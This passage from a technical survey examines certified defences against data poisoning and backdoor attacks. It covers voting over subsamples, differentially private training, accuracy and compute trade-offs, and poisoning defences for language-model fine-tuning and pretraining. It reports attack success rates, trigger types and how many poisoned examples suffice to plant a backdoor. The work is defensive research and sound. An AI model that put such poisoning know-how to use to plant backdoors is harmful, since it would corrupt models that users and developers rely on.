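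Subsampling explains the difference. RAB's noise has to hide all 260 alterations, which together move the training set by a distance of about 16 (the square root of 260). A random subsample of 50 images would contain only one altered image on average, so much weaker noise can hide the attack.

The advantage over plain bagging disappears quickly as the permitted changes grow. On MNIST, limiting the change to each altered training image to a distance of 1 gave much larger certificates than plain bagging, but at a distance of 2 the two were nearly equal. Adding the white three-by-three-pixel square from Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor to a black corner changes the image by a distance of 3. A certificate for changes of up to 1 does not cover even that small trigger, and a sticker on a road sign would usually be a much larger change, so the guarantee is useful mainly against faint triggers.

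Noise also reduces accuracy. When there was no poison, plain bagging always certified more test images than bagging with noise. Label noise was especially harmful, since the label is the only information a model gets about the correct answer. It improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. In the task of telling 1s from 7s, strong noise on features and labels extended the certificates to a poison share of 3.5%. Rose and Oprea write that they do not yet understand well how to balance subsampling against noise.

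Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, combine fixed partitions with noise on the test input. If the attack reaches r of N partitions and the trigger alone could shift the vote share by at most t, the two together can shift it by at most

r/N + (1 − r/N) · t.

With 10 of 100 partitions poisoned and t = 0.2, the total is 0.28, so the prediction is safe if the gap exceeds 56 percentage points. The defender can train the 100 models once and reuse them for every certificate.

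### Differentially private training

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from, by making the result almost independent of any one person's record. The same property limits a poisoner. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition in *Abstract Gradient Training*. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

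P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) is in S) + δ.

Suppose the result is the trained model's answer for one road sign, δ is 0 and ε is 0.1. Suppose also that, over the random choices in training, a model trained on clean data answers "stop" 90% of the time and "speed limit" 10% of the time. Each changed example can raise or lower these probabilities by a factor of at most e^0.1. After 16 changes, the probability of "speed limit" is therefore at most 49.5%, and "stop" is still the more likely answer. With a seventeenth change the limit rises to about 55%, so the guarantee no longer ensures that "stop" is more likely.

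The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, a version of ordinary step-by-step training. At each step, the computer:

1. forms a batch by including each training example independently with a small probability;
2. computes each example's gradient and shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length;
3. adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise to the total and adjusts the model.

The length limit caps how much a poisoned example can contribute, and the noise hides much of that contribution. Drawing batches at random strengthens the guarantee, because an example has no direct effect on steps that leave it out. Ordinary training also uses random batches, but without the limit and the noise they provide no such guarantee.

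In their MNIST experiments, Saxena and colleagues included each of 60,000 images in a batch with probability 128/60,000. The noise had a standard deviation of three times the length limit. They observe that, at such settings, random batches have nearly the same effect as using every example with the noise divided by the inclusion probability. This makes the noise about 1,400 times the largest contribution of one example per step. Small effects accumulate over many steps, however. For T steps with inclusion probability γ and relative noise σ, the approximation implies that a prediction with a probability p of at least one half on clean data keeps its majority while

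r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / (γ√T),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Eight epochs take about 3,750 steps, so with p = 0.9 the limit is about 29 inserted or deleted images. Training for twice as long lowers it to about 20.

With 1,200 partitions and the same vote shares, the certificate would cover 480 changes. Private training lets each model learn from the whole dataset, although the noise takes away part of that benefit.

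Saxena and colleagues improved the private-training certificate in two ways. They track the smallest δ for every ε instead of a single pair of values, which loses less information when they combine thousands of steps, and they consider each mix of insertions and deletions separately. They also found that a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD did not account for the fact that the possible effect on each step grows with the number of poisoned examples, and they derived a corrected version for comparison.

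Their guarantee concerns the probability of an answer over all the random choices in training. Training one private model gives a defender only one sample, which isn't enough to determine that probability. As with bagging, certifying a prediction requires training many models and counting their answers. Saxena and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and their certificates do not cover poisoning of that pretraining data.

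Abstract Gradient Training certifies predictions from a single training run, so it needs no ensemble. At every training step, it computes a range that is certain to contain each parameter's value under any attack within the budget. If every model inside the final ranges gives the same answer, that answer is certified. The ranges can be wider than any real attack could achieve, so the method may fail to certify a prediction that is safe. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that future work could combine the method with voting. This would replace the assumption that one poisoned example controls a whole model with a calculated limit on that example's effect.

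## Accuracy lost by training on fewer examples

Training on subsamples or partitions usually lowers accuracy, because each model has fewer examples to learn from. The size of the loss depends on how much the model was still gaining from extra examples.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples. On many tasks it roughly follows a power law,

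error(n) = a · n^(−b) + c.

Here c is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The rest, a · n^(−b), is the reducible error, and the exponent b determines how fast it shrinks. Training on a fraction q of the examples adds

a · n^(−b) · (q^(−b) − 1)

to the error. If the full dataset has already brought the reducible error close to zero, this addition is small even at a low keep rate.

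Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, fitted such curves to the results of 127 graduate students, who trained six kinds of standard model on 18 datasets. The students used between 1% and 100% of the training data, and each smaller set was part of the larger ones. Nobody had poisoned the data, so the results also show what a defender loses by training one model on one subsample. The table below is calculated from three of the fitted curves. "Error" is the chance that the model ranks two cases from different classes in the wrong order.

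| Task and model | Training examples | Exponent b | Error with all | With half | With a tenth | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High incomes, boosted trees | 36,178 | 0.679 | 8.1% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| Departing telecom customers, boosted trees | 5,634 | 0.417 | 15.7% | 16.4% | 19.0% | 27.4% |
| Wine quality, random forest | 5,198 | 0.194 | 10.0% | 11.5% | 15.7% | 24.5% |

For the income task, a is 2.669 and the floor, c, is 0.079. With all 36,178 examples, the reducible error is 2.669 × 36,178^(−0.679), or about 0.002, so nearly all of the error is the floor. Keeping a tenth of the data multiplies the reducible error by 10^0.679, or 4.8, but adds less than one percentage point to the total error. Reducing the data by another factor of ten, to 1% of the original, adds almost four more points. The wine task has the smallest exponent but loses more accuracy than the income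 task at a keep rate of 0.1, because its fitted floor is zero and all of its error is reducible.

The median exponent was 0.325 for random forests, 0.480 for boosted trees and 0.830 for linear models. At these values, keeping a tenth of the data multiplies the reducible error by 2.1, 3.0 and 6.8 respectively. These multipliers are rough because the power law fitted only about 78% of the curves well, and Ding found that the exponent varied by about 14% between students who followed the same instructions on the same data.

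Large image tasks can lose far more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied Deep Partition Aggregation to 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Share of the data per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.53% | – |
| 1/3 | 32.88% | 35.92% |
| 1/4 | 24.02% | 32.06% |
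| 1/7 | 18.56% | 25.96% |
| 1/16 | 10.93% | 18.29% |

The networks for smaller partitions also had narrower layers, to save computation, but the narrower layers explain little of the accuracy loss. A network as narrow as those in the third row reached 50.72% when trained on all the data. The number of training steps may matter more. Each network made the same number of passes through its own data, so one with a quarter of the data took about a quarter as many steps. Longer training might recover some accuracy, but it would also increase the model's exposure to any poison in its partition.

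Voting recovers part of the lost accuracy by cancelling errors that differ between networks. It can't correct errors that most of the networks make because they all have too little data. Wang and Feizi conclude that, in practice, a vote is accurate only if the base models are already fairly accurate.

The protection a defender gains in return for lost accuracy depends on the attack. In the same study, an attacker added a trigger to 1,281 training images, 0.1% of the total. When the trigger was a single black pixel, the attack succeeded 67.36% of the time against one network trained on all the data and 4.48% of the time against a vote of four networks. With a 16-by-16-pixel black square, the rates were 99.49% and 99.08%. The vote lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in both cases.

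### Choosing the size of the subsamples

A defender who wants certificates has a further reason to use small subsamples. Jia and colleagues found on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 that larger subsamples improve accuracy without an attack but make certified accuracy fall faster as the number of poisoned examples grows.

The certificate formula shows why the fall has to be faster. Even if every possible base model agreed, a CIFAR-10 prediction could be certified against at most 345 poisoned images with subsamples of 100 images, 69 with subsamples of 500 and 34 with subsamples of 1,000. Beyond these limits, certified accuracy is zero however good the models are. The study uses a larger default subsample for the harder task. The default is 30 images for handwritten digits, where the limit is 1,370 poisoned images, and 500 for the photographs in CIFAR-10.

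Very easy tasks allow even smaller subsamples. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* trained models to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using about ten images each. Nearly all the models were more than 80% accurate. Certified accuracy stayed above zero until the attacker could poison about 855 of the 13,007 training images.

Small subsamples also tend to be unbalanced. When 30 examples are drawn at random from a dataset of ten equally common digits, about 37% of subsamples are missing at least one digit. The same paper found that base models tend to predict whichever class is most common in their own subsample. That class differs between subsamples, so the models' votes are split, which lowers accuracy and weakens the certificates. The paper proposes giving rarer classes more weight in training, but this can't help a model whose subsample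 lacks a class.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The conflict between accuracy and robustness may affect every defence, not just voting. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs s clean examples to predict a given test input accurately, any defence trained on n examples can tolerate at most on the order of n/s poisoned ones. They assume an attacker who knows the source of the clean data and can both insert and delete examples.

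If the dataset has n = 50,000 examples and the learner needs s = 5,000, the limit is on the order of ten poisoned examples. With ten, a random sample of 5,000 contains one on average, so a sample of the size the learner needs is no longer reliably clean. The conjecture doesn't specify the constant factor, so the true limit could be five or thirty, but not thousands. A vote among models trained on ten disjoint partitions of 5,000 examples withstands at most five insertions or deletions, within a constant factor of the limit. If the learner needed only 500 examples, the limit would rise to about 100.

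The value of s differs between test inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that handwritten 1s are usually easier to learn than 6s, 8s and 9s, which look more alike, so an attacker should need more poison to change the prediction for a 1.

They give proofs for three idealised tasks:

- The examples already fall into perfect clusters, one per class, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of classes.
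- The labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise each one. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs.
- Each class is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same spread.

They also offer a more general argument. Suppose the correct answer for a test photograph depends on which of two possible sources the data came from, and let δ be the total variation distance between the sources. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the sources apart. An attacker can make n examples from one source look exactly like examples from the other by changing δn of them on average. If s is about 1/δ, then δn is about n/s, which matches the conjecture.

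However, s can be much larger than 1/δ when labels are noisy. Suppose that annotators give a sign its true label 55% of the time and the same wrong label otherwise. Identifying the true label with 90% confidence takes about 160 annotations. With 10,000 annotations, n/s is about 60, but an attacker would have to flip about 500 labels to tie the vote. These two numbers differ by a larger factor as the labels get noisier, because the number of flips needed shrinks in proportion to the majority's lead, while n/s shrinks in proportion to the square of that lead. For a task like this, the conjectured limit is too low, and pooling all the data is safer than voting over small parts of it.

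Where the conjecture does hold, a more data-efficient learner makes the defence stronger. Wang and colleagues tested this with better data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images. Their base models matched the accuracy of the earlier ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on German road signs, which allowed more partitions. At similar certified accuracy, the number of poisoned examples the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the road signs.

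A defender can estimate how many partitions a task allows by training a few models on small fractions of the data to find how much a model needs for acceptable accuracy. Wang and Feizi recommend dividing the size of the dataset by that amount. Estimating the number this way takes far less computation than training a complete ensemble for each possible number of partitions.

### Who bears the loss

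The extra errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) links the shape of a learning curve to how often different situations occur. If K situations are equally common, the fraction the learner has not mastered after n examples is e^(−n/K). If a few situations are common and many are rare, as with words in a language, the curve follows a power law.

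In the second case, most of what remains to be learned is rare. If a learner can master a situation from one example, cutting a dataset from 10,000 examples to 1,000 mainly affects situations that occur between once in 10,000 examples and once in 1,000. The learner would probably see these in the full dataset but may miss them in the subsample. To the extent that this simple model is realistic, a power-law curve suggests that random deletion mostly reduces accuracy on rare cases.

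Suppose 20 of 10,000 training photographs show a rare sign warning of tractors. At a keep rate of 0.1, two of them remain on average, and 12% of draws contain none. These figures are the same as for the 20 poisoned examples earlier, because random deletion is as likely to remove a legitimate example as a poisoned one. It can therefore prevent a model from learning rare legitimate cases as well as rare attacks.

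Voting doesn't solve this problem. If a base model needs at least four photographs of the tractor sign to recognise it, only about 13% of the models will have enough, and the rest will outvote them. A certificate against 20 deletions guarantees that the prediction would stay the same if any 20 examples were removed, including all 20 photographs of the tractor sign. But a model with no examples of a class normally can't predict that class, so the vote can't both identify a tractor sign correctly and have this certificate. If the 20 photographs instead show ordinary stop signs in snow, a certified correct answer is possible, but only if the models could have learned to recognise them from other stop signs.

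*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured how deleting training images affects accuracy on a model's worst class. It tested random deletion and several methods that choose which images to keep. With every method, worst-class accuracy tended to be highest when 80% to 90% of the data remained. One selection method had good average accuracy but removed entire classes of CIFAR-100 when it kept a tenth of the data. Random deletion has no systematic preference for easy classes.

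### Sparing the small groups

A defender can reduce the harm by deleting a larger share of some classes than others. Vysogorets and colleagues propose training a model on all the data first and measuring its error rate for each class. The defender then keeps a larger fraction of the examples in classes with high error rates, choosing at random within each class. On CIFAR-100, halving the dataset this way raised one network's worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six points. Keeping all the data and giving difficult classes more weight raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

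They explain the effect with two equally common classes of points on a line. The classes are centred at −1 and 1, and the second is twice as spread out as the first. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. Deleting half of the first class at random moves the boundary towards that class, and both error rates become 9.1%. Deleting examples uniformly from both classes would keep them in the same proportions, so the boundary would on average stay close to where it was.

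Removing examples from large groups can improve accuracy on small ones, even when most of the data is removed. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) randomly removed examples from only the majority groups in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and kept 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had an error rate of 15.1% on its worst group and 11.1% on average. A smaller model trained on all the data, with extra weight on the minority groups, had almost the same average error but a worst-group error of 25.6%.

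*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a mathematical reason why discarding data sometimes reduces worst-group error. The outermost points of each class determine where a support vector machine puts its boundary. A larger sample from a bell-shaped distribution contains more extreme points, so a large class pushes the boundary towards a small one. Thinning the large class to the same size removes this imbalance. The paper proves that thinning makes no difference for distributions without tails, such as points spread evenly over an interval.

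These methods weaken the protection against poisoning, because the chance of keeping an example depends on its class or group. If the defender keeps every example in a small group, an attacker who can place poison there loses none of it. If the defender keeps 3.4% of the data overall, the poison's share of the data then rises to about 29 times its original level. Attackers may also exploit quotas based on error rates by mislabelling examples of a class, which raises its error rate and causes the defender to keep more of it.

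### Pretrained features

A defender can get higher accuracy from small subsamples by starting from a network pretrained on another large dataset. This network converts each image into features that largely separate the classes, so each base model only has to learn which features go with which label. If the features separated the classes perfectly, this would be the cluster task from the Lethal Dose proofs, where the number of examples needed depends only on the number of classes. Ten classes might then need a few dozen examples instead of thousands.

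Jia and colleagues raised their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using features from a pretrained network, Inception-v3, with only 100 training images per base model. Good features may also help with rare groups, because a model could then learn to recognise a tractor sign from just two photographs left in its subsample.

The certificate then depends on the pretrained network being clean. Every base model uses the same network, so a backdoor in it can change all the votes at once. Such a backdoor is hard to rule out because pretraining datasets are often too large to inspect.

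If no suitable pretrained network exists, the defender can instead add the same set of trusted examples to every subsample, as *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* suggests. In the paper's experiments, more trusted examples raised certified accuracy at every attack size, and the gain was largest for small subsamples. The paper also considers an attacker who can poison only one class, such as the digit 9. The defender can then train one classifier on all the images of the other nine digits and use the vote only to decide whether an image is a 9. The classifier reached 99.1% accuracy, and the vote was more than 95% accurate with subsamples of ten images.

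An attacker can't poison features computed by a fixed formula, because they aren't learned from data. Wang and colleagues described CIFAR-10 images by the directions of their edges and had each base model compare a test image with similar training images. If the defender can accept low accuracy on clean data, a vote among these models withstands many more poisoned images than a vote among neural networks.

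## Computing cost of one subsample and of many

Training on a single subsample takes less computing than training on all the data, and predictions take about the same amount as before. If the defender trains several models and combines their predictions by vote, the computing needed for training depends on how the data is divided, and every prediction requires running all the models.

### Training one model

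For a neural network, a keep rate of q multiplies the work in each epoch by q. Wang and Feizi took 5.3 hours on one graphics card (GPU) to train a network for 20 epochs on 1.28 million photographs. At the same speed, 20 epochs on a random tenth of the photographs would take about 32 minutes.

Subsampling saves more computation for some learners, such as a kernel support vector machine, which draws curved boundaries by comparing pairs of training examples. Its training time typically grows between n² and n³ for n examples, so keeping a tenth of the data cuts training time to between a hundredth and a thousandth. It also reduces memory use. The full table of pairwise similarities for the 60,000 images of MNIST has 3.6 billion entries and fills about 29 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For a random 6,000 images, the table has 36 million entries and fills 0.29 gigabytes.

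### Training many models

With N base models and m examples each, one epoch processes N·m examples. The table compares this with one pass over the full dataset:

| Scheme | Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Passes over the dataset per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subsample, q = 0.1 | MNIST | 1 | 6,000 | 0.1 |
| Random subsamples | MNIST | 1,000 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Random subsamples | MNIST | 1,000 | 100 | 1.7 |
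| Random subsamples | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Disjoint partitions | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Finite Aggregation | CIFAR-10 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 32 |

Training on disjoint partitions always takes one pass over the data in total, however many partitions there are. For a kernel machine, voting can take much less computation than training once on all the data. For example, 1,000 subsamples of 100 images each need 10 million pairwise similarities in total, 360 times fewer than the full MNIST training set needs.

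These figures assume that every model trains for the same number of epochs. A network trained on 100 examples in batches of 100 gets only one adjustment per epoch, so it may need many more epochs than one trained on the full set. If it needs 20 times as many, the 1.7 passes become 33.

Jia and colleagues timed bagging against the two other certified defences described earlier, differential privacy and random flipping of pixels and labels, and found bagging the fastest. All three methods trained 1,000 models to tell 1s from 7s, but bagging trained each model on 50 images and the other two used all 13,007. The other two therefore processed 13 million images per epoch, 260 times bagging's 50,000. The difference in running time is smaller than that because of fixed overheads, such as starting each training run. The researchers used this small two-digit task because the other two methods were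 too slow for larger ones. Bagging still processed 3.8 times as many images per epoch as ordinary training of one model.

The base models don't depend on one another, so a defender with enough machines can train them all at once. Jia and colleagues used a server with eight GPUs. They also reused the same 1,000 models for every test image, because training a new set for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images would have required ten million models. Calculating the certificate from the models' votes takes very little computation.

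### Prediction and storage

A defender trains the N models once but has to run all of them for every prediction. If only the predicted answer matters, the defender can stop running models once the remaining votes can't change the winner, but this saves at most about half of the work. Certifying the full lead requires votes from all N models.

Storage also grows with N. The network that Jia and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has about 270,000 parameters and takes up roughly a megabyte, so 1,000 copies take up about a gigabyte, about seven times the size of the training images.

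Training and prediction both take less computation if the base models share a pretrained network. The defender runs the shared network once per image and passes its features to N small classifiers. Inception-v3 produces 2,048 features, so a linear classifier for ten classes has 20,490 parameters. A thousand of these classifiers have about as many parameters as Inception-v3, and running them adds very little to the time the shared network takes.

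### Making the base models smaller

Wang and Feizi questioned whether a model trained on a small part of the data needs to be as large as one trained on all of it. They tested Deep Partition Aggregation, introduced in the previous section, only on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a test set of 50,000 photographs.

Their rule divides the width of each layer by √N. A layer's width is its number of channels, and the work in most layers is proportional to the channels coming in times the channels going out. Halving the width therefore cuts the work to a quarter, and four half-width networks should together take about as long to make a prediction as one full-width network. Training should become cheaper still, because each photograph passes through only one of the narrow networks. The measured times on one GPU were:

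| Models | Width of each | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 74 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 7 | 48 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

Sixteen models took 5.7 times as long as one to classify the images. Full-width models would have taken 16 times as long, but the saving was still well short of the ideal. The first layer always receives three colour channels and the last always produces 1,000 class scores, so the work in those two layers falls only in proportion to the width. Wang and Feizi expect larger savings when the original network is wider or the task has fewer classes.

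Training takes less time because the layers are narrower, not because the data is split. A single network of width 64 trained on all the data took 3.4 hours, almost the same as the four networks of width 64.

Sixteen models take 2.4 hours less to train than the full-width network but add 64 seconds of prediction time for every 50,000 images, so the time saved is used up after about seven million predictions. The times in the table are for batches of 512 images. With batches of 128, the sixteen models took 119.4 seconds, and a service that handles images one at a time would probably be slower still.

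Preparing the partitions also takes some computation, because the examples in each one must be in a fixed order. Earlier implementations sorted images by comparing them pixel by pixel. Wang and Feizi instead multiply each pixel value by a random weight, add up the results and take the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. Sorting by this one number is faster than comparing images of 12,288 values each. Two different images are extremely unlikely to get the same number, and attackers who don't know the weights can't easily control which partition an image goes into.

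### How many models a dataset can support

The rule from the previous section divides the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs. Wang and Feizi call the result the data-to-complexity ratio. They checked it on easier and harder versions of the same task by counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the top 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 guesses.

Suppose the target accuracy is 85% with 100 guesses. One network trained on a quarter of the data reached 85.71%, and one trained on a seventh reached 81.20%, so the rule gives a limit of about four models. The vote still reached 86.85% with nine models and fell below the target only with sixteen, at 83.17%. The rule's limit is low because it leaves out the accuracy that voting adds to a single model. The trial network on a quarter of the data took 0.8 hours to train.

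Splitting the data three ways lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points when the model had to name the exact class, but by only 4.3 points when it was allowed 100 guesses. Voting therefore suits large datasets with coarse categories much better than those with fine ones.

### How the vote did against a backdoor

Wang and Feizi also varied the number of poisoned images in the backdoor attack described in the previous section, whose trigger was a black pixel or square. These are the attack success rates:

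| Trigger | Poisoned images | One model | 4 models | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 56.86% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 64 | 85.22% | 78.34% | 56.71% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 92.21% | 83.50% |
| One pixel | 384 | 0.52% | 0.37% | 0.20% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 4.48% | 0.35% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 66.90% | 2.13% |

A vote of 16 models can be certified against at most eight insertions, so none of these results follows from the certificates. Wang and Feizi attribute them to "poisoning overfitting", in which an attack weakens when the training set shrinks but the poisoned share stays the same. A network whose training set contains only a few poisoned images can memorise them one by one without learning that the square matters in other photographs.

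Results for different numbers of models give a rough test of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images each model receives or on their share of its training data. Each model received about 427 poisoned images both when 1,281 were split among three models and when 3,843 were split among nine. The one-pixel attack succeeded 15.45% of the time against three models and 16.93% against nine, although the poison share was three times as high with nine, so the number seems to matter most for this trigger. With eight poisoned images per model, however, the large-square attack succeeded 56.86% of the time against four models and 83.50% against sixteen, where the share was four times as high. The networks also differed in width, which could explain part of either result.

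### Fine-tuning language models

For language models, voting is practical in fine-tuning, at least with small models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* describes a vote among 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy trained on 100 of 50,000 examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The ensemble took under two hours on one GPU.

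The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a tool of the attacker's choice. No single model was fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the splitting reduced accuracy.

Prediction was the slow part. One model took 0.3 seconds, and 500 run one after another took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation. Training only the last three of the model's 16 layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, because all 500 copies shared the first 13 layers, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

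Generating text makes the delay worse, because the models' votes on each token must be counted before any model can go on to the next. The models can instead vote on phrases of several tokens, which takes fewer rounds. But longer phrases scatter the votes over slightly different wordings, which weakens the certificate.

Training the 20 preference-trained models for the same study's vote, described earlier, took no more computation than training one model, since the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 for 250. The vote lowered the attack success rate in every comparison, across three models of one to four billion parameters and four target subjects. The largest rate for a single model, 48.9%, fell to 5.73%. Some of this improvement may have come from the shorter training, since each voter had a twentieth as many steps to learn the attack. Testing one of the 20 models alone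 would have separated the effect of shorter training from the effect of voting.

### Turning the vote back into one model

A defender can avoid the lasting cost of prediction by training one new model to imitate the ensemble. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, did this with language models of seven and eight billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model, called a teacher, on the data from each supplier.
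2. Write a new response to every training prompt, token by token. In the simplest version, each possible token gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new responses.

In one test, two teachers had both learned to end their answers with a joke, and each had also learned a different unwanted opening word. The teachers' combined output kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses, and the student's output kept it in 301. No response in either set contained an unwanted opening word. The defender runs all the teachers once, to write the student's training responses, and afterwards runs only the student.

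The method relies on the poison reaching only a minority of the teachers. When Narang and colleagues relaxed the rule so that agreement among three of four teachers was enough, harmful medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one badly trained teacher to 36 in 80 with three. They divided the data by supplier. A random division would spread a large attack over all the teachers, which could then all produce the attacker's behaviour.

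The student also has no certificate. One altered response in its training data could in principle change any of its answers, so a guarantee would require certifying every response the teachers generated and using prompts from a trusted source.

### Pretraining

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to defend the pretraining of a language model by voting. The computation needed for training doesn't rule it out by itself. The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Twenty models of that size, each trained on a separate twentieth of the text, would need about the same total computation as that one model, because computation grows with parameters times tokens. Overlapping subsamples would need far more. For example, twenty models each trained on a random half of the text would need the same computation as ten full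 training runs.

The obstacle to partitioning is model quality, because each model would have one training token per parameter instead of the usual 20. To restore the ratio, the defender would have to shrink each model to 650 million parameters, and would then have a vote among 20 small models instead of one large model. A certificate against the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor needs at least 500 partitions, even if all the models agree. Each partition would then hold 520 million tokens, the usual amount for a model of 26 million parameters, which is less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the backdoor experiments.

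Partitioning the training data could reduce the computation needed to remove poison after it is found. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), removing the effects of poisoned pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch. If a defender trains one model on each of 20 partitions and traces the problem to one document, only one model needs retraining. If the problem comes from 250 documents scattered at random, all 20 models would almost certainly need it. With 500 partitions, the same 250 documents would require retraining about 197 models, or roughly 40% of the original computation.
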